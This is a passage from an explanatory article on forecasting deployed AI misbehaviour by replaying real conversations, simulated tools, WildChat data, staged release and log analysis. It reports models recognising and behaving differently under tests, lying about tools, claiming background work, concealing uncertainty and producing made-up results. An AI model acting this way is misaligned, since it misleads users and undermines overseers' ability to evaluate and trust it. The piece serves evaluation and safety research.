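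Predicting its frequency was harder. For GPT-5.4, simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) is its real rate after release, then

r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

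The first factor on the right measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The second measures the effect of using older conversations. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. OpenAI has since fixed the software, but the published forecasts come from the old version.

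A developer can run a similar check before release by replaying the current model's conversations to the current model. If the simulated rate of a misbehaviour is far from the real rate, the developer has little reason to trust the forecast for the next model in that category.

The age of the conversations matters too. Rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The team sampled from long periods to cover seasonal differences, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

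### Whether a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI says that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers don't want. To see how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation:

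| Source of the transcript | Classed as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |

Many of the conventional evaluations were recognizable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified mostly came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model.

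A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning during each task for mentions of being in an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of such evaluations, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

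A model may suspect a test more often than its written reasoning shows. Anthropic estimated from Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Models can also recognise tests built from real tasks. When outside testers repeated tasks from real use inside their own evaluation software, Mythos Preview could tell the copies from the originals with 78% accuracy. Prompts written from clusters might be harder to recognise as tests than exam questions are, but none of these experiments compared the two.

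### Simulating tools for agents

An agent's next action may depend on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the result of each action. They took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

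The invented results were much more realistic when the simulator had four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that the same action could produce the same result or the same error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run harmless commands
- a searchable collection of real tool results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of a session's final part and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences, and a realistic session doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

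When GPT-5.4 answered its own old sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is some evidence that the simulations are accurate. Forecasting a new model is harder, because the original session is less helpful when the new model takes a different path. The published comparison with real rates covers only GPT-5.4.

### WildChat as a public substitute

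Outside researchers can't replay a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could take their place. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

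This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of five OpenAI models, reports that WildChat also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. An outside group with access to the model before release and to its tool calls could therefore have found the behaviour from public data.

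The factor of 2.44 is an average, and in the companion analysis 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they cannot show whether a rate has doubled.

OpenAI's graders could also read the models' full reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a grader has to see a model's doubts to know that the model hid them.

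WildChat worked worst for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times those in the rest. An error factor can't be less than 1, so the six would have to average at least 37. That is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They may have calculated the two averages differently. It is still plausible that WildChat did worse on these six categories, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

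WildChat is useful for testing a newly discovered context only if it contains examples of it. A researcher who found 50 eviction letters there could replay them to models from several companies, which no single developer can do with its private logs.

### Uses that a new ability will create

Replayed conversations all come from contexts that already existed, so they can't reveal new ones. Suppose the next model can send email from a tenant's account. In the old logs, people asked for a letter and copied it out themselves. Giving the new model an email tool during the replay would show whether it sends a letter without permission, but not whether people will start asking it to negotiate with a landlord for three weeks, because nobody asked the old model to do that.

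The effect on a forecast can be large. If a share w of use after release falls in new contexts, then

overall rate = (1 − w) × rate in old contexts + w × rate in new contexts

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies in the old contexts and in 1,000 of every 100,000 in the new ones, which make up 3% of use. The overall rate is then about 40 per 100,000. A perfect simulation based on old conversations would forecast 10 per 100,000, and replaying ten times as many old conversations wouldn't change that.

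Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do. They studied four successive releases of the same product, so the results may not apply to the first model with a major new ability. The method may also miss very rare failures, because they may not appear in the sample.

Written tests can cover some of the new uses, since anyone who knows about the email tool can imagine someone using it to negotiate with a landlord. But they only cover uses that somebody thinks of, and the developer has to let people use the model to find the rest.

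### Staged release

A developer can limit the harm from unforeseen uses by releasing a model to a small group first, monitoring its use and keeping the ability to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing evaluations had missed and that staff saw during limited internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures.

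OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a single replay is clean, the model may simply not have tried again, so each situation needs several replays.

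Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows why replay can't replace this stage. Before staff could use an early version in the company's coding tools, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it in about a dozen ways, including replaying a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents. The tests revealed some problems, including made-up results, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic says the tests missed it because the worst behaviours were rare, the automated tests struggled to imitate very long sessions, and the short deadline drew attention to the most obvious failures.

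Anthropic also describes how testing with a small group limits the variety of use as well as the damage, a tension that affects any staged release. An AI company's employees will give a coding agent plenty of difficult work, but few of them will ask in Tigrinya for help fighting an eviction. The developer can reduce this problem by adding different kinds of users at each stage and waiting for enough use from each before expanding. Even then, the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns about its alignment tests.

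### Repeated log analysis

Once the model is in general use, the developer can cluster its conversations again to look for contexts that the old logs didn't contain. The developer can also search for failures that nobody has described. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found.

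Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became clear only when the user came back to complain. A replay that stopped at the original request would have caught the mistake only if the grader was already checking for it.

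The method can miss a harmful answer that leaves the user satisfied. Sheahan reports that the models detected some problems the users hadn't noticed, but the search still began with a change in mood. A tenant pleased with a polite letter that concedes the case would show no such change. Clustering by context could find that conversation, which is a reason to run both analyses.

Each analysis can feed the next round of tests. Suppose a model that can send email comes out in March, and by April its logs contain a cluster of conversations in which people have it negotiate with their landlords. The developer adds this context to its record, writes a grader for it, and replays those conversations to the model planned for June. The developer should also replay recent conversations from the rest of the logs, because they may contain new uses that nobody has noticed yet.
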